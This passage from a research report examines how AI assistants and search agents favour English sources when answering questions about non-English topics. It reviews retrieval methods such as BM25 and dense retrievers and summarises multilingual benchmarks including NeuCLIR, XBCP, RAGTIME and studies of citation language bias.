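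Failed searches and substitute sources caused 71.5% of errors across all languages. The test with search switched off also suggests that poor search results contribute to errors. When the researchers extended it from English to the other languages, search helped least in Hindi, where it raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 15 percentage points, compared with 31 in English. Part of the Hindi gap arises because BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots did worse in every language. But they still did worse in Hindi on education stories alone.

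The citations also lean towards English. In answers to Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. It received 3.1% of the citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the most-cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi. The citations were spread over many sites, so these two shares don't show whether English or Hindi pages were cited more overall. The two Gemini models cited redirect links that hide the underlying site, so the counts provide little information about those models.

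The Russian results show that citing English sources does not necessarily lower accuracy. English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of the citations in answers to Russian questions, while RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet, received 2.2%. Yet accuracy in Russian was close to accuracy in English, and three of the six chatbots did better in Russian than in English. This is probably because English-language media closely cover many of BBC Russian's subjects, such as the war in Ukraine. The assistants struggled with more obscure Russian stories, however. Finding no relevant material caused 48.8% of the errors in Russian, compared with 38.8% overall.

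The good Russian result is weak evidence of how well assistants search sources inside Russia. The BBC's pages are open to readers abroad and well indexed. Some AI companies do not crawl them because the BBC forbids it, but the same facts were usually available elsewhere. A question about a regional ministry's budget or a discussion in a closed VK group would be a much harder test. The study also included no Chinese questions.

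The English citations do not show which language the chatbots searched in. Suzgun and colleagues list four possible reasons for them: English sources may cover the events best, the models may favour English because of their training, the search engines may rank English pages higher, or the models may write English queries. They also ran everything from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get. Separating these causes would require the companies' internal search records.

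### Commercial data on ChatGPT

Marketing firms have come closer to observing the searches themselves. Peec AI, which sells a tool for tracking brands in AI answers, analysed more than 20 million searches that ChatGPT ran for over 10 million prompts. It kept only prompts written in a language of the user's country, such as Polish prompts from Poland. In February 2026, Rudzki reported in *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* that 43% of the searches for non-English prompts were in English.

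Two of Rudzki's other figures appear to conflict. He writes that ChatGPT ran at least one English search in every non-English session, but also that it added English searches in nearly 78% of cases, ranging from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish. Peec AI repeats both claims in its documentation.

The 78% figure is safer to use because it fits better with the totals, which imply about two searches per prompt. If every non-English prompt had led to at least one English search, English would account for at least half of the searches, which is more than the reported 43%. If 78% of them had, the minimum would be 39%. This assumes that non-English prompts led to as many searches as the rest. Both claims could also be true if a session contained several prompts, but Rudzki does not define a session.

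The English searches can change the meaning of a question as well as its language. When Rudzki asked in Spanish for the best cosmetics brands, ChatGPT searched once in English and once in Spanish, and added the word "global" to the Spanish query. Its answer named no Spanish brands. But his examples are mostly about shopping and companies, and ChatGPT may choose its search language differently for a question about provincial policy. His firm also sells a remedy for the problem he describes.

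Website logs, which record the pages that ChatGPT fetches, provide a second set of figures. Search Engine Land's *Should multilingual websites add English pages for AI visibility?* reports an analysis of 26 multilingual websites by OMcollective, a Belgian marketing agency. When ChatGPT fetched a page to answer a user, it took the English version 65–79% of the time. At the median, the English share of these visits was about 2.6 times the English share of visits by Google's crawler to the same site. OpenAI's training crawler showed no such skew, which suggests that the skew towards English arises when ChatGPT answers a question.

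The agency found almost no tilt in Microsoft's Copilot, with an index of 1.07 where 1 is neutral, and a slight tilt away from English in Google's AI answers, at 0.79. It calculated these two figures from citations and search impressions, so they are not directly comparable with the ChatGPT figure. Some of the ChatGPT results come from only a handful of sites. A more basic problem is that a website's log does not record the language of the user's question, so some of the English fetches may have served people who asked in English.

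A preference for English can still do harm where a site's language versions differ. One bank in the data had updated its rates in Dutch and French but left an old English PDF online, and an assistant quoted the old rates. An assistant could likewise cite the less complete English version of a Chinese government website even when the full Chinese version is accessible.

### Measurements by researchers

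The best research measurement of search language comes from CocoonBench, which Zeng and colleagues at Tencent and several universities built to test whether agents can switch from a language that lacks the evidence. Each of its 200 questions depends on people, places or things that have no English or Chinese name in the researchers' data, and the names an agent needs are spread over at least two other languages. In one question, the agent must identify a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian to find the town that connects them. Ten models answered each question in English, in Chinese and in a third language related to the subject. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest, at 33.8%.

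Successful agents relied less on English. Once an agent had searched in one of the necessary languages, English made up 33.5% of its later queries in successful runs and 40.9% in failed ones. Successful agents also tended to start using a necessary language sooner, at the fourth search step instead of the sixth. These are correlations, and harder questions could cause both more English searching and more failures.

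Yet staying in English was seldom the main problem. Only 5.8% of the failures that the researchers could classify involved an agent that stayed in the language of the question or got stuck in English. In 22.2% the agent switched to a language that did not help, and in 37.8% it used only some of the necessary languages. In another 32.3% it used all the necessary languages but did not find or connect the evidence.

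These results are consistent with Peec's if agents often search in English but rarely search only in English. The agents in CocoonBench also had up to 1,000 turns per question, which gave them many chances to try other languages. An ordinary chatbot that runs two to four searches has far fewer chances, so it is probably more likely to miss local sources by using all its searches on English.

Asking the question in a relevant foreign language instead of English raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. It raised the share of runs that used all the necessary languages by 15.3 points, but it also raised the share that took a wrong language route by 13.0 points. An analyst who only translates a question into Russian may therefore gain little.

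CocoonBench covers Russian better than Chinese, because Russian is among the languages needed for many of its questions and its design excludes names that have a Chinese form. The benchmark tests obscure facts about people and places, so it does not measure how well agents find policy documents. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) keeps the questions in English and spreads the evidence over 12 languages. Its results point to problems in both finding and using that evidence.

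### The case for searching in English

Searching in English can be a sensible choice. Rudzki suggests that ChatGPT does it because English pages have more links and other signs of authority, and because half of the internet's content is in English. OBDILCI estimates the English share at only about 20%, though English has a large lead over Chinese on the most visited sites. The case for searching in English is stronger for languages with far fewer pages than Chinese.

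English searches can also return a wider range of outlets. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested three search engines and four language models with questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries. It measured variety by the effective number of outlets, which is low when the same few outlets keep appearing. Across all nine countries, Google's figure was 124 for searches in English from the United States and 76.5 for searches in the local language from the country itself. Bing and Yahoo showed much smaller differences.

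Users of the language models mostly did not get this advantage. The variety of the models' results changed little with language or location, and in English it was usually lower than the search engines'. Domestic outlets made up 41.3% of the news sources that search engines returned to local users, and the models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, so current assistants may do better.

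Some assistants find fewer sources when the question is not in English. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared answers to mental health questions in seven languages, not including Chinese or Russian. English questions returned an average of 12.3 sources, and questions in the other languages returned 9.2. Much of the difference came from questions that returned no sources. ChatGPT, for example, returned none for 23% of the Japanese questions, while Perplexity's results were similar in every language.

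The best argument for searching in English about censored countries is that people who write in English often work outside the censor's control. An English search could find the full ChinaTalk article on AI companions instead of 36Kr's abridged translation. A search in the local language can also return more state-controlled media. In the BBC study, some of GPT-4o mini's answers to Arabic questions cited the Arabic site of RT, a Russian state broadcaster.

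The language of a page is a poor guide to whether it was censored. Meduza and BBC Russian publish in Russian outside the Kremlin's control, and outlets in Taiwan publish in Chinese. Chinese state media also publish a great deal in English. An assistant looking for uncensored reporting on Russia may find more of it in Russian than in English.

English reporting also has little local detail. A foreign journalist might cover the launch of Sichuan's subsidy scheme but is unlikely to follow each city's payments. For this request, the assistant would need to search in Chinese for the rules and payment records, and in English for foreign companies' filings and for criticism that Chinese outlets could not print. Even the successful agents in CocoonBench ran about a third of their later searches in English.

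## How search ranks documents written in another language

An English search can return a Chinese page only if the search engine can connect the English words with the Chinese ones. Most ranking methods either count the words that the query and the document share (word matching) or compare numerical representations of their meaning (dense retrievers). An engine can also translate the query or the documents first, then search in one language. Search companies do not publish exactly how they combine these methods, so most of the evidence comes from tests of openly available ones.

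### Word matching and translation

BM25 is the standard word-matching formula. It gives a document points for each query word that appears in it and adds them up:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. If n of the collection's N documents contain the word, then IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1). The setting k limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and b sets the penalty for long documents.

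Suppose an analyst searches for "Sichuan hydrogen truck subsidies" and the relevant document is a short Chinese notice that reads 四川省已拨付燃料电池汽车以奖代补资金 ("Sichuan province has paid out the reward funds for fuel-cell vehicles"). None of the four English words appears in the notice, so f is 0 for each and the total is 0, the same score as an unrelated Chinese document such as a recipe.

Now suppose the engine has translated the notice into English. In an invented collection of a million documents, 10,000 contain "Sichuan", which gives the word an IDF of 4.6. If the notice is of average length and contains the word once, the rest of the formula equals 1 and the notice scores 4.6. It gains another 3.9 if the translation uses "subsidies", which appears in 20,000 documents. If "hydrogen" appears in 5,000 documents and "truck" in 20,000, an English news article of the same length that contains each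 of the four words once would score 17.7. The article would rank far above the translated notice, even if it only summarises the notice.

Translating the query takes less computation than translating the documents, because the engine has to translate only a few words. But those few words give the translator little context, so it may choose the everyday Chinese word for "subsidy" instead of the official phrase. An assistant that writes its own Chinese query is also translating the query, though it can try several wordings. Translating the documents gives the translator whole sentences to work from, but the engine must translate its entire index in advance.

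### Comparing meanings

A dense retriever turns each text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training moves the vectors of texts with similar meanings closer together. The engine computes the documents' vectors in advance and ranks them by their similarity to the query's vector, usually measured as the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

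The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A perfect multilingual retriever would give the Chinese notice and its English translation the same vector. In practice, the vectors also contain some information about the language each text is written in.

An invented example with three numbers per vector shows how this can hurt ranking. The first number stands for hydrogen vehicles, the second for government payments and the third for language, with 1 for English and −1 for Chinese. The individual numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings.

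| Text | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| English query about subsidies for hydrogen trucks | (2, 2, 1) | |
| Chinese notice about the payments | (2, 2, −1) | 0.78 |
| English article about hydrogen trucks that mentions subsidies in passing | (2, 1, 1) | 0.95 |

The notice matches the subject of the query exactly, but the English article ranks higher because of its language.

Several studies have found this bias in real retrievers. *SHIFT* (2026) reports that leading multilingual models disproportionately favour documents in the query's language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) removed the correct documents from each list of 20 results, counted the languages of the rest, and found that irrelevant passages in the query's language took up much of the list.

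The size of the bias depends on the model. According to *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025), a dense retriever spread its results over far more languages than BM25, which mostly returned documents in the language of the query. But *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that multilingual-E5, a widely used dense retriever, was almost as biased as BM25. XLM-R, an older model, tended to return too many English documents and too few Chinese and Russian ones when the query and document were in different languages. Training the models to separate matching texts from non-matching ones substantially reduced the bias.

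To correct this, *SHIFT* estimates the average difference between the vectors of two languages and subtracts it from the foreign documents' vectors. In the example above, the difference is (0, 0, −2). Subtracting it turns the Chinese notice into (2, 2, 1), which has a similarity of 1 to the query and ranks first. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) tried a simpler fix on Arabic and English collections, taking ten passages from each language regardless of their scores. This improved retrieval by about 3–5% with one dense retriever and about 20% with another.

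Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each document on a shortlist and reorders the list. It cannot recover a document that missed the shortlist, and it can add a bias of its own. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that current rerankers favour documents in English and in the query's language. With one popular reranker, documents in these languages made up about 60% of those selected.

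### NeuCLIR and native documents

NeuCLIR tested how well these methods work on documents written in Chinese, Persian and Russian. It ran from 2022 to 2024 as a track, or shared task, at TREC, an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Research teams searched the same documents with the same queries, and human assessors judged the results. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) reports 172 submissions from twelve teams in the first year. *Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024) describes two tasks added in the second year, one that combined all three languages in a single ranked list and one that used Chinese scientific abstracts.

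The news collection holds about 10 million articles from 2016 to 2021. *NeuCLIRBench* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2025) combined the queries from the three years, about 150 per language, and compared a range of methods. Its main measure, nDCG@20, adds up the assessors' grades for the first 20 results, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the total for a perfect ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. The table shows the average score across the three languages.

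| Method | Query in the documents' language | English query |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 without translation | 0.397 | |
| BM25 with a machine-translated query | | 0.376 |
| BM25 with machine-translated documents | | 0.429 |
| BGE-M3 Sparse, word matching with learned weights | 0.317 | 0.061 |
| E5 Large, dense | 0.327 | 0.289 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, dense | 0.545 | 0.555 |
| Three retrievers combined | 0.583 | 0.590 |

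Word matching almost fails when the query is in English and the documents are untranslated. BM25, a word-matching method, works reasonably well after translation. Searching machine-translated documents even beat searching the originals with queries translated by people. One possible reason is that machine translation turns several Chinese or Russian expressions into the same common English word, which makes matching easier.

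The best single dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, performed no worse when the query was in English. This is encouraging for an analyst who cannot write Chinese, but the collection had no original English articles, so the test could not show whether the retriever favours documents in the query's language.

Scores were lower when the engine ranked all three languages in one list. Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 0.555 to 0.423, and Lawrie and colleagues conclude that mixing languages makes ranking harder. But in their results, this retriever scored only 0.429 on the same combined collection after machine translation into English, so most of its drop probably came from the different queries and the larger collection, not the mix of languages. The mix did lower E5 Large's score, from 0.293 on the translated collection to 0.205 on the original one.

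A good system may find nearly all the relevant documents but rank many of them too low for an assistant to read. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top system for Chinese included 99% of the known relevant documents in its list of 1,000, but only 84% in its first 100. That system searched both the original documents and their translations, then used a large generative model to rerank the results. The most effective system for Russian used only the originals, so translation is not always necessary. On Chinese scientific abstracts, neural methods scored about 0.3 higher than methods based on word statistics.

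### XBCP

A good ranking score does not guarantee a good answer, because an agent runs many searches and must also use what it finds. XBCP, the benchmark in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, tests this whole process. It adapts *BrowseComp-Plus*, a set of hard English questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. Even in the English version, the choice of retriever matters. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of those questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

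For XBCP, the researchers kept all 830 questions in English and used GPT-5.4 to translate the supporting documents into 11 languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The single-language version has all the evidence for a question in one language, while the mixed version assigns each document a language at random. Both versions include English as a twelfth language, so about a twelfth of the evidence stayed in English.

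The study tested four agents: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the small and large versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The five retrievers were BM25 and four dense retrievers, but DeepSeek ran only with BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. DeepSeek with Qwen3-Embedding-8B performed best by a wide margin.

| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | English evidence | Mixed languages | Single language per question |
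|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64.7% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| Evidence recall | 72.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| Searches per question | 28.5 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| Calibration error | 11.9% | 17.0% | 19.4% |
| Citation precision | 85.8% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Citation recall | 61.3% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Evidence recall, the share of known supporting documents that appeared in any of the agent's searches, fell by 13 points in the mixed version and 19 in the single-language one. The problem is slightly worse than the 42.3% accuracy suggests, because the single-language version includes 70 questions with English evidence. Without them, accuracy was about 39.6%.

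BM25 did much worse, as expected from its formula. DeepSeek's accuracy with BM25 fell from 45.1% to 18.6% in the mixed version and 17.5% in the single-language one, and its evidence recall fell from 51.1% to about 18% in both. Word matching works better across languages that share an alphabet, since names and other terms may be spelled the same. In the single-language version, BM25 found 21.7% of the German evidence but only 3.4% of the Chinese, while the dense retriever found 56.9% of the Chinese.

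A dense retriever does not always help. When the large GPT-OSS searched with multilingual-E5, evidence recall fell from 25.3% to 6.6% in the single-language version, lower than its 8.2% with BM25. This fits the strong query-language bias that *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* found in multilingual-E5.

Results also varied with the language of the evidence. With the better dense retriever, DeepSeek answered 71.4% of the questions whose evidence was in English, 58.0% of those in German, 51.4% in Chinese and 20.3% in Japanese. Each group has only about 70 questions, and the questions differ between groups, so small differences between languages mean little.

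The agents searched more when the evidence was in other languages, but this did not make up for the loss. When the researchers had the small GPT-OSS put more effort into each question, it did better in every version, but the disadvantage of foreign evidence remained. At high effort, it ran about 29 searches per question and answered 15.2% correctly in the single-language version. It reached the same accuracy on English evidence at low effort, with about two searches.

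Before each search, an agent often writes out what it has found and what it still needs. Adding this text to the small GPT-OSS model's queries raised its accuracy by 2.7 points in the single-language version and by 3.3 points on English evidence, and slightly reduced the number of searches.

The agents also became worse at judging their own answers. Calibration error measures the gap between the confidence an agent states and how often it is right. If answers given with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the gap is 20 points. DeepSeek's calibration error rose from 11.9% to 19.4%, and the large GPT-OSS model's rose from 42.5% to 57.5%. An analyst therefore cannot rely on an agent's stated confidence to tell whether it missed the foreign evidence.

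### Failing to find and failing to use

To separate retrieval from reading, the researchers gave three of the agents, but not DeepSeek, all the supporting documents directly, much as Lu and colleagues did in *DeepResearch-Slice*.

| Agent | Own searches: English evidence | Own searches: single language | Evidence supplied: English | Evidence supplied: mixed | Evidence supplied: single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
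| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9% | 11.9% | 90.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% | 15.2% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6% | 18.0% | 93.9% | 90.0% | 89.2% |

Giving the agents the evidence raised their accuracy greatly in every version, so finding it was the largest problem. But they still scored 5 to 13 points lower with single-language evidence than with English evidence, so reading across languages also lowers accuracy.

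If the losses from reading and searching multiply, as in the formula for coverage, their sizes can be roughly compared. The small GPT-OSS kept 86% of its English accuracy when it only had to read the foreign-language evidence (77.6 / 90.4), but 36% when it also had to find it (11.9 / 32.9). Searching must then have reduced accuracy to about 42% of what it would otherwise have been, because 0.86 × 0.42 ≈ 0.36. For the other two agents, the corresponding figures were 44% and 49% for searching, and 90% and 95% for reading. The loss from reading may be larger in a real search, because the supplied evidence didn't include distractors, which are documents that look relevant but do not contain the answer.

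Translating the question and instructions into the language of the evidence lowered accuracy by a further 5.9 points for the small GPT-OSS model and 5.4 for the large one. The researchers conclude that these models follow instructions better in English. The test did not include searching, so it is not evidence against writing search queries in Chinese.

Citations also got worse in the single-language version. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that belong to the known evidence, and recall is the share of that evidence that the agent cited. DeepSeek lost 15 percentage points of precision and 13 of recall. The large GPT-OSS model's precision fell by about half, from 50.9% to 26.3%.

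In the single-language version, the large GPT-OSS sometimes cited documents but none of the right ones. In 66% of these cases, its searches had never returned a correct document, and it cited English distractors instead. In the other 34%, it had retrieved at least one correct document but cited something else. A preference for citing English, which other experiments test directly, could explain some of this second group.

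### English distractors and other limits of XBCP

The distractors in XBCP appear to have stayed in English. The paper describes translating only the supporting documents, and its analysis of citations refers to "English negative documents." Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus* dataset page lists about 100,000 documents in the original collection. XBCP lists 5,040 pieces of evidence, so about 95% of its collection would still be in English.

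This gives the distractors an advantage, because a retriever that favours the query's language will rank the English distractors higher and the translated evidence lower, as in the three-number example. This advantage may explain why Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost so much in XBCP and nothing in NeuCLIR, where it had no original English documents to choose from. The answers to XBCP's questions are also harder to find, because finding them requires combining several clues, whereas a NeuCLIR query states its subject directly. Translating the distractors too would show how much of the loss comes from the distractors being in English.

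The advantage is partly realistic. On the open web, Chinese documents that answer an English query about China also compete with many English pages, some of which discuss the subject without containing the answer. XBCP may therefore be a fair model of a search for a few Chinese documents on a subject with heavy English coverage. It may be a poorer model of a search for the payment rules of a Sichuan city, where there might be few competing English pages.

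Translated evidence also differs from native evidence. GPT-5.4 translated pages originally written in English, so their terms probably match an English query more easily than Chinese official language would. Bilingual experts checked 200 documents per language and rated their accuracy, on average, from 4.1 out of 5 for Zulu to 4.9 for Portuguese, with 4.8 for Chinese. Most of the translations therefore seem usable, but an error in one name or date can still make a question harder or impossible to answer.

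XBCP includes neither Russian nor Arabic, and the researchers ran each combination only once. Its fixed collection has no logins, blocked sites or censored pages. An agent searching the real Chinese web would face those obstacles in addition to the losses XBCP measures. BrowseComp-ZH, another benchmark, uses the Chinese web, but its questions are in Chinese, so it does not test English queries.

### RAGTIME and cited reports

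TREC's RAGTIME track, which succeeded NeuCLIR in 2025, avoids some of these limits. Its collection contains about a million native news articles each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, published between August 2021 and July 2024. Systems receive a request in English and must write an English report that cites the articles.

The assessors wrote requests for which they could find important facts in at least two of the four languages. They then turned the facts a good report should contain into short questions with answers, called nuggets. A report gets credit for a nugget only if it states the fact and the cited documents support it, so missing nuggets show what the report left out.

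NeuCLIR ran this kind of task in 2024, with each report based on one foreign language. Lawrie and colleagues found that the best systems answered fewer than half of the nugget questions and that only about 30% of their citations pointed to relevant documents. In the 2025 track, thirteen teams took part across the report and retrieval tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best short reports covered only about 23% of the nuggets. In the most reliable system's reports, citations fully supported 64% of the sentences.

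These short reports were limited to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, and each request had an average of 16 nuggets, so lack of space probably explains some of the omissions. Longer reports covered up to 64% of the nuggets, but a program scored those, and it gave much higher scores than the human assessors did. For one set of short reports, it put nugget coverage at 50%, while the assessors put it at 23%. The human scores are also imperfect, because an error left about a third of the citation judgments missing and the organisers filled them in with GPT-5 Mini.

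English documents make up a quarter of the collection but a larger share of what most systems cited. In the long reports based on all four languages, English made up 25–58% of the distinct documents each team cited, and Russian made up 9–26%. The team that cited the four languages most evenly used about seven documents in each, and its reports still covered 52–60% of the nuggets by the automatic score.

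The citation counts do not prove a bias towards English, because the relevant facts may not be spread evenly across the languages. English articles in the collection are also typically longer than Russian or Arabic ones, so they may contain more usable facts. A fairer test would compare the citations in each language with the number of relevant documents the assessors found in that language. The 2026 track keeps Chinese, English and Russian but replaces Arabic with Spanish.

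### Losses that remain without a language mismatch

Better ranking would not be enough if the models also do worse at ordinary tasks in other languages. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on tasks in a simulated phone with apps like email and a calendar. They translated the instructions and the contents of the apps into ten languages, including Chinese but not Russian or Arabic, so the agent worked within one language and did not have to match an English question with foreign documents.

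Every agent did worse outside English. The researchers counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. On this measure, the average drop ranged from 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On tasks that required finding information in the apps, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 95.6% in English to 83.0% in the other languages, and GPT-5.4 fell from 92.4% to 83.5%. Among four sizes of an earlier Qwen model, the largest had the widest gap, at 12.7 points, while the other three ranged from 7.5 to 10.4.

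Caciolai and colleagues compared Claude's failed attempts in other languages with its successful ones in English to find what caused the performance gap. They attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to errors in translating the tasks and 10% to the program that graded the results. An AI system did most of this sorting, and human reviewers agreed with it in 91% of the 140 cases they checked. The breakdown applies only to Claude Opus 4.7, so the model's share could differ for other agents.

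GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls in other languages than in English. As in XBCP, the extra calls did not explain which tasks it got right. Calls rose no more on tasks where its accuracy fell than on tasks where its accuracy stayed steady.

In one OmnilingualGAIA2 task, the agent had to find calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Chinese, Japanese and Spanish translations used words for job titles instead, so the agent filtered by occupation and found nothing. XBCP also relies on machine translation, so some of its apparent reading loss may come from faulty documents rather than from the agents.

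## How models choose between sources in different languages

An assistant can find a document and still not use it, as the large GPT-OSS model sometimes did in XBCP. One possible cause is language preference, a model's tendency to use or cite one source over an equally relevant one because of its language.

To test whether a model favors sources in a particular language, researchers give it the same content in different languages, control the order of the documents and record which ones it uses. Citation counts alone cannot show such a preference, because the best pages may be in English.

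### Citing the same document in two languages

For *Linguistic Nepotism* (2026), Ki, Carpuat and colleagues took 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with a set of relevant English web pages. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report with citations for each question. The researchers kept a sentence only if at least two of three other models picked the cited page as its best support and a separate program confirmed that the page supported it. This left 792 sentences.

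They then gave six open models each sentence, the question and the documents, and stopped the text just before the citation number. The number the model considered most likely to come next counted as its citation. In one version, all the documents were in English. In the others, the cited document was a machine translation into one of eight languages, while everything else stayed the same, including the order. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

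citation accuracy gap = accuracy with the cited document in the target language − accuracy with it in English

Llama-3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when the document was in English and 74.1% of the time when it was in Chinese.

| Model | Accuracy in English | Gap: Russian | Gap: Chinese | Gap: Arabic | Gap: Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4% | −5.3 | −7.5 | −7.9 | −14.4 |
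| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6% | −12.2 | −13.4 | −15.0 | −32.2 |
| Aya23 8B | 60.0% | −11.9 | −13.7 | −16.8 | −37.6 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0% | −8.2 | −9.5 | −10.4 | −28.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2% | −9.1 | −10.8 | −7.8 | −12.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9% | −11.4 | −11.8 | −18.6 | −18.6 |

Every model did best in English. The average gap was about 8 points for Spanish, 10 for Russian, 11 for Chinese and 24 for Swahili. The two Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, but their gaps for Chinese were similar to those of the other models.

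For all six models, the gap was largest when the cited document was in the middle of the prompt. Models often make poor use of the middle of a long prompt, and a foreign language adds to the problem. This could matter for a deep research agent that collects dozens of documents, because most of them will be in the middle.

The gap does not measure preference alone. The sentences were in English, so even a model with no preference for English sources may have failed to cite the Chinese document because it was worse at matching English with Chinese. Ki and colleagues found no meaningful link between the gap and translation quality, but this does not rule out weaker comprehension as a cause.

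In a second test, the researchers gave the models one relevant passage and one irrelevant passage on a related subject. Compared with when both passages were in English, accuracy was lower when only the relevant passage was in another language and higher when only the irrelevant one was. The models therefore sometimes cited an irrelevant English passage over a relevant foreign one, and rejected foreign distractors more easily than English ones. XBCP's English distractors may have lowered accuracy in a similar way.

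### English or the language of the question

The questions in those tests were in English, so a preference for English would look the same as a preference for the question's language. Ki and colleagues therefore translated the questions, had o3 write reports in the same languages, and tried four arrangements of the documents. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question's language and the rest were in English. If the arrangement made no difference, each arrangement would come first about 12 times. The models seem to have used the matching language as a clue to which document to cite.

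*Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2025), an earlier study, found the same tendency in both searching and writing. The researchers invented a festival and a war so that models could not answer from their training data. They wrote differing accounts of each and translated them to produce documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Across eight retrievers, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question, compared with 20% if the five languages had been evenly represented.

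The researchers then gave language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two differing accounts, usually in different languages. On average, 42% of the answers drew on the document in the question's language, 30% drew on one in another language, only 9% drew on both, and the rest matched neither.

The shares depended heavily on the type of question. For broad questions, such as a request for everything about the festival, they were 57% for the document in the question's language and 25% for the foreign one. When a question asked for a fact that only one document contained, the shares were almost equal, at 41% and 40%. An analyst who already knows that a Chinese notice contains a payment clause can ask about it, but one who makes a broad request may never learn about it.

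When neither document was in the question's language, the models tended to choose the one in the language with more text online. They used the English document 49% of the time, German 44%, Chinese 42%, Hindi 41% and Arabic 40%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these differences may be larger or smaller in newer models.

The two preferences are compatible because models tend to favor the language of the question first and often English next. *All Languages Matter* found both preferences in rerankers. A third factor is which language the evidence is in. In the test collection used in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), English Wikipedia contained the known correct passages for 73% of the questions and Chinese Wikipedia for under 1%. Translating Chinese questions into English raised the share of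 correct passages found from 16.5% to 26.5%, as expected when most of the answers are in English.

Park and colleagues used a regression to correct for how the evidence was distributed across languages, the size of each collection and other differences. Before the correction, retrievers given Chinese questions had almost equal preference scores for Chinese documents (45.8) and English ones (45.4). Afterwards the scores were 50.6 and 38.7. They conclude that most of the apparent preference for English comes from the distribution of evidence. Their figures support this better for Chinese than for some European languages, because English still scored slightly higher than the question's own language for French, Italian and Spanish questions. The distribution of evidence also cannot explain the citation gap that Ki and colleagues measured, because the documents in that study had the same content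 in every language.

Both preferences put Chinese and Russian sources at a disadvantage when an analyst asks in English. If the analyst asks in Chinese, the two preferences conflict, which may help Chinese documents but could also cause the assistant to neglect English ones.

### When sources in different languages disagree

A preference for one language does the most harm when the sources contradict each other. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested 12 models on collections of up to 34 news articles in two languages. They inserted two sentences that gave different answers to the same question, such as who first sang for an invented band.

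Suppose an English article names a singer as Delcroft and a Russian one names him as Ashwren. The researchers ask the model for the singer's name, then swap the languages of the two articles and ask again. If the model switches from Delcroft to Ashwren, its answer matched the English article both times. If it answers "Delcroft" both times, something other than language determined its answer, such as the position of the article or the name itself.

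The researchers used only the cases in which the choice followed the language. If p is the chance that a model chooses the first of two languages, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). At zero, the model is equally likely to choose either language, and at 2, it chooses the first about 7.4 times as often as the second. The researchers estimated one figure for each pair of languages, across all the models and all five question languages. Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, the true figure has a 95% chance of being in the interval. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no preference.

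| Comparison | 95% interval, 1,000 words of articles | 95% interval, 25,000 words | Odds at 25,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English over Russian | 2.68 to 4.16 | 2.01 to 3.64 | 7 to 38 |
| Chinese over Russian | 2.53 to 3.96 | 2.54 to 4.17 | 13 to 65 |
| Chinese over English | −0.66 to 0.61 | −0.04 to 1.28 | 0.96 to 3.6 |

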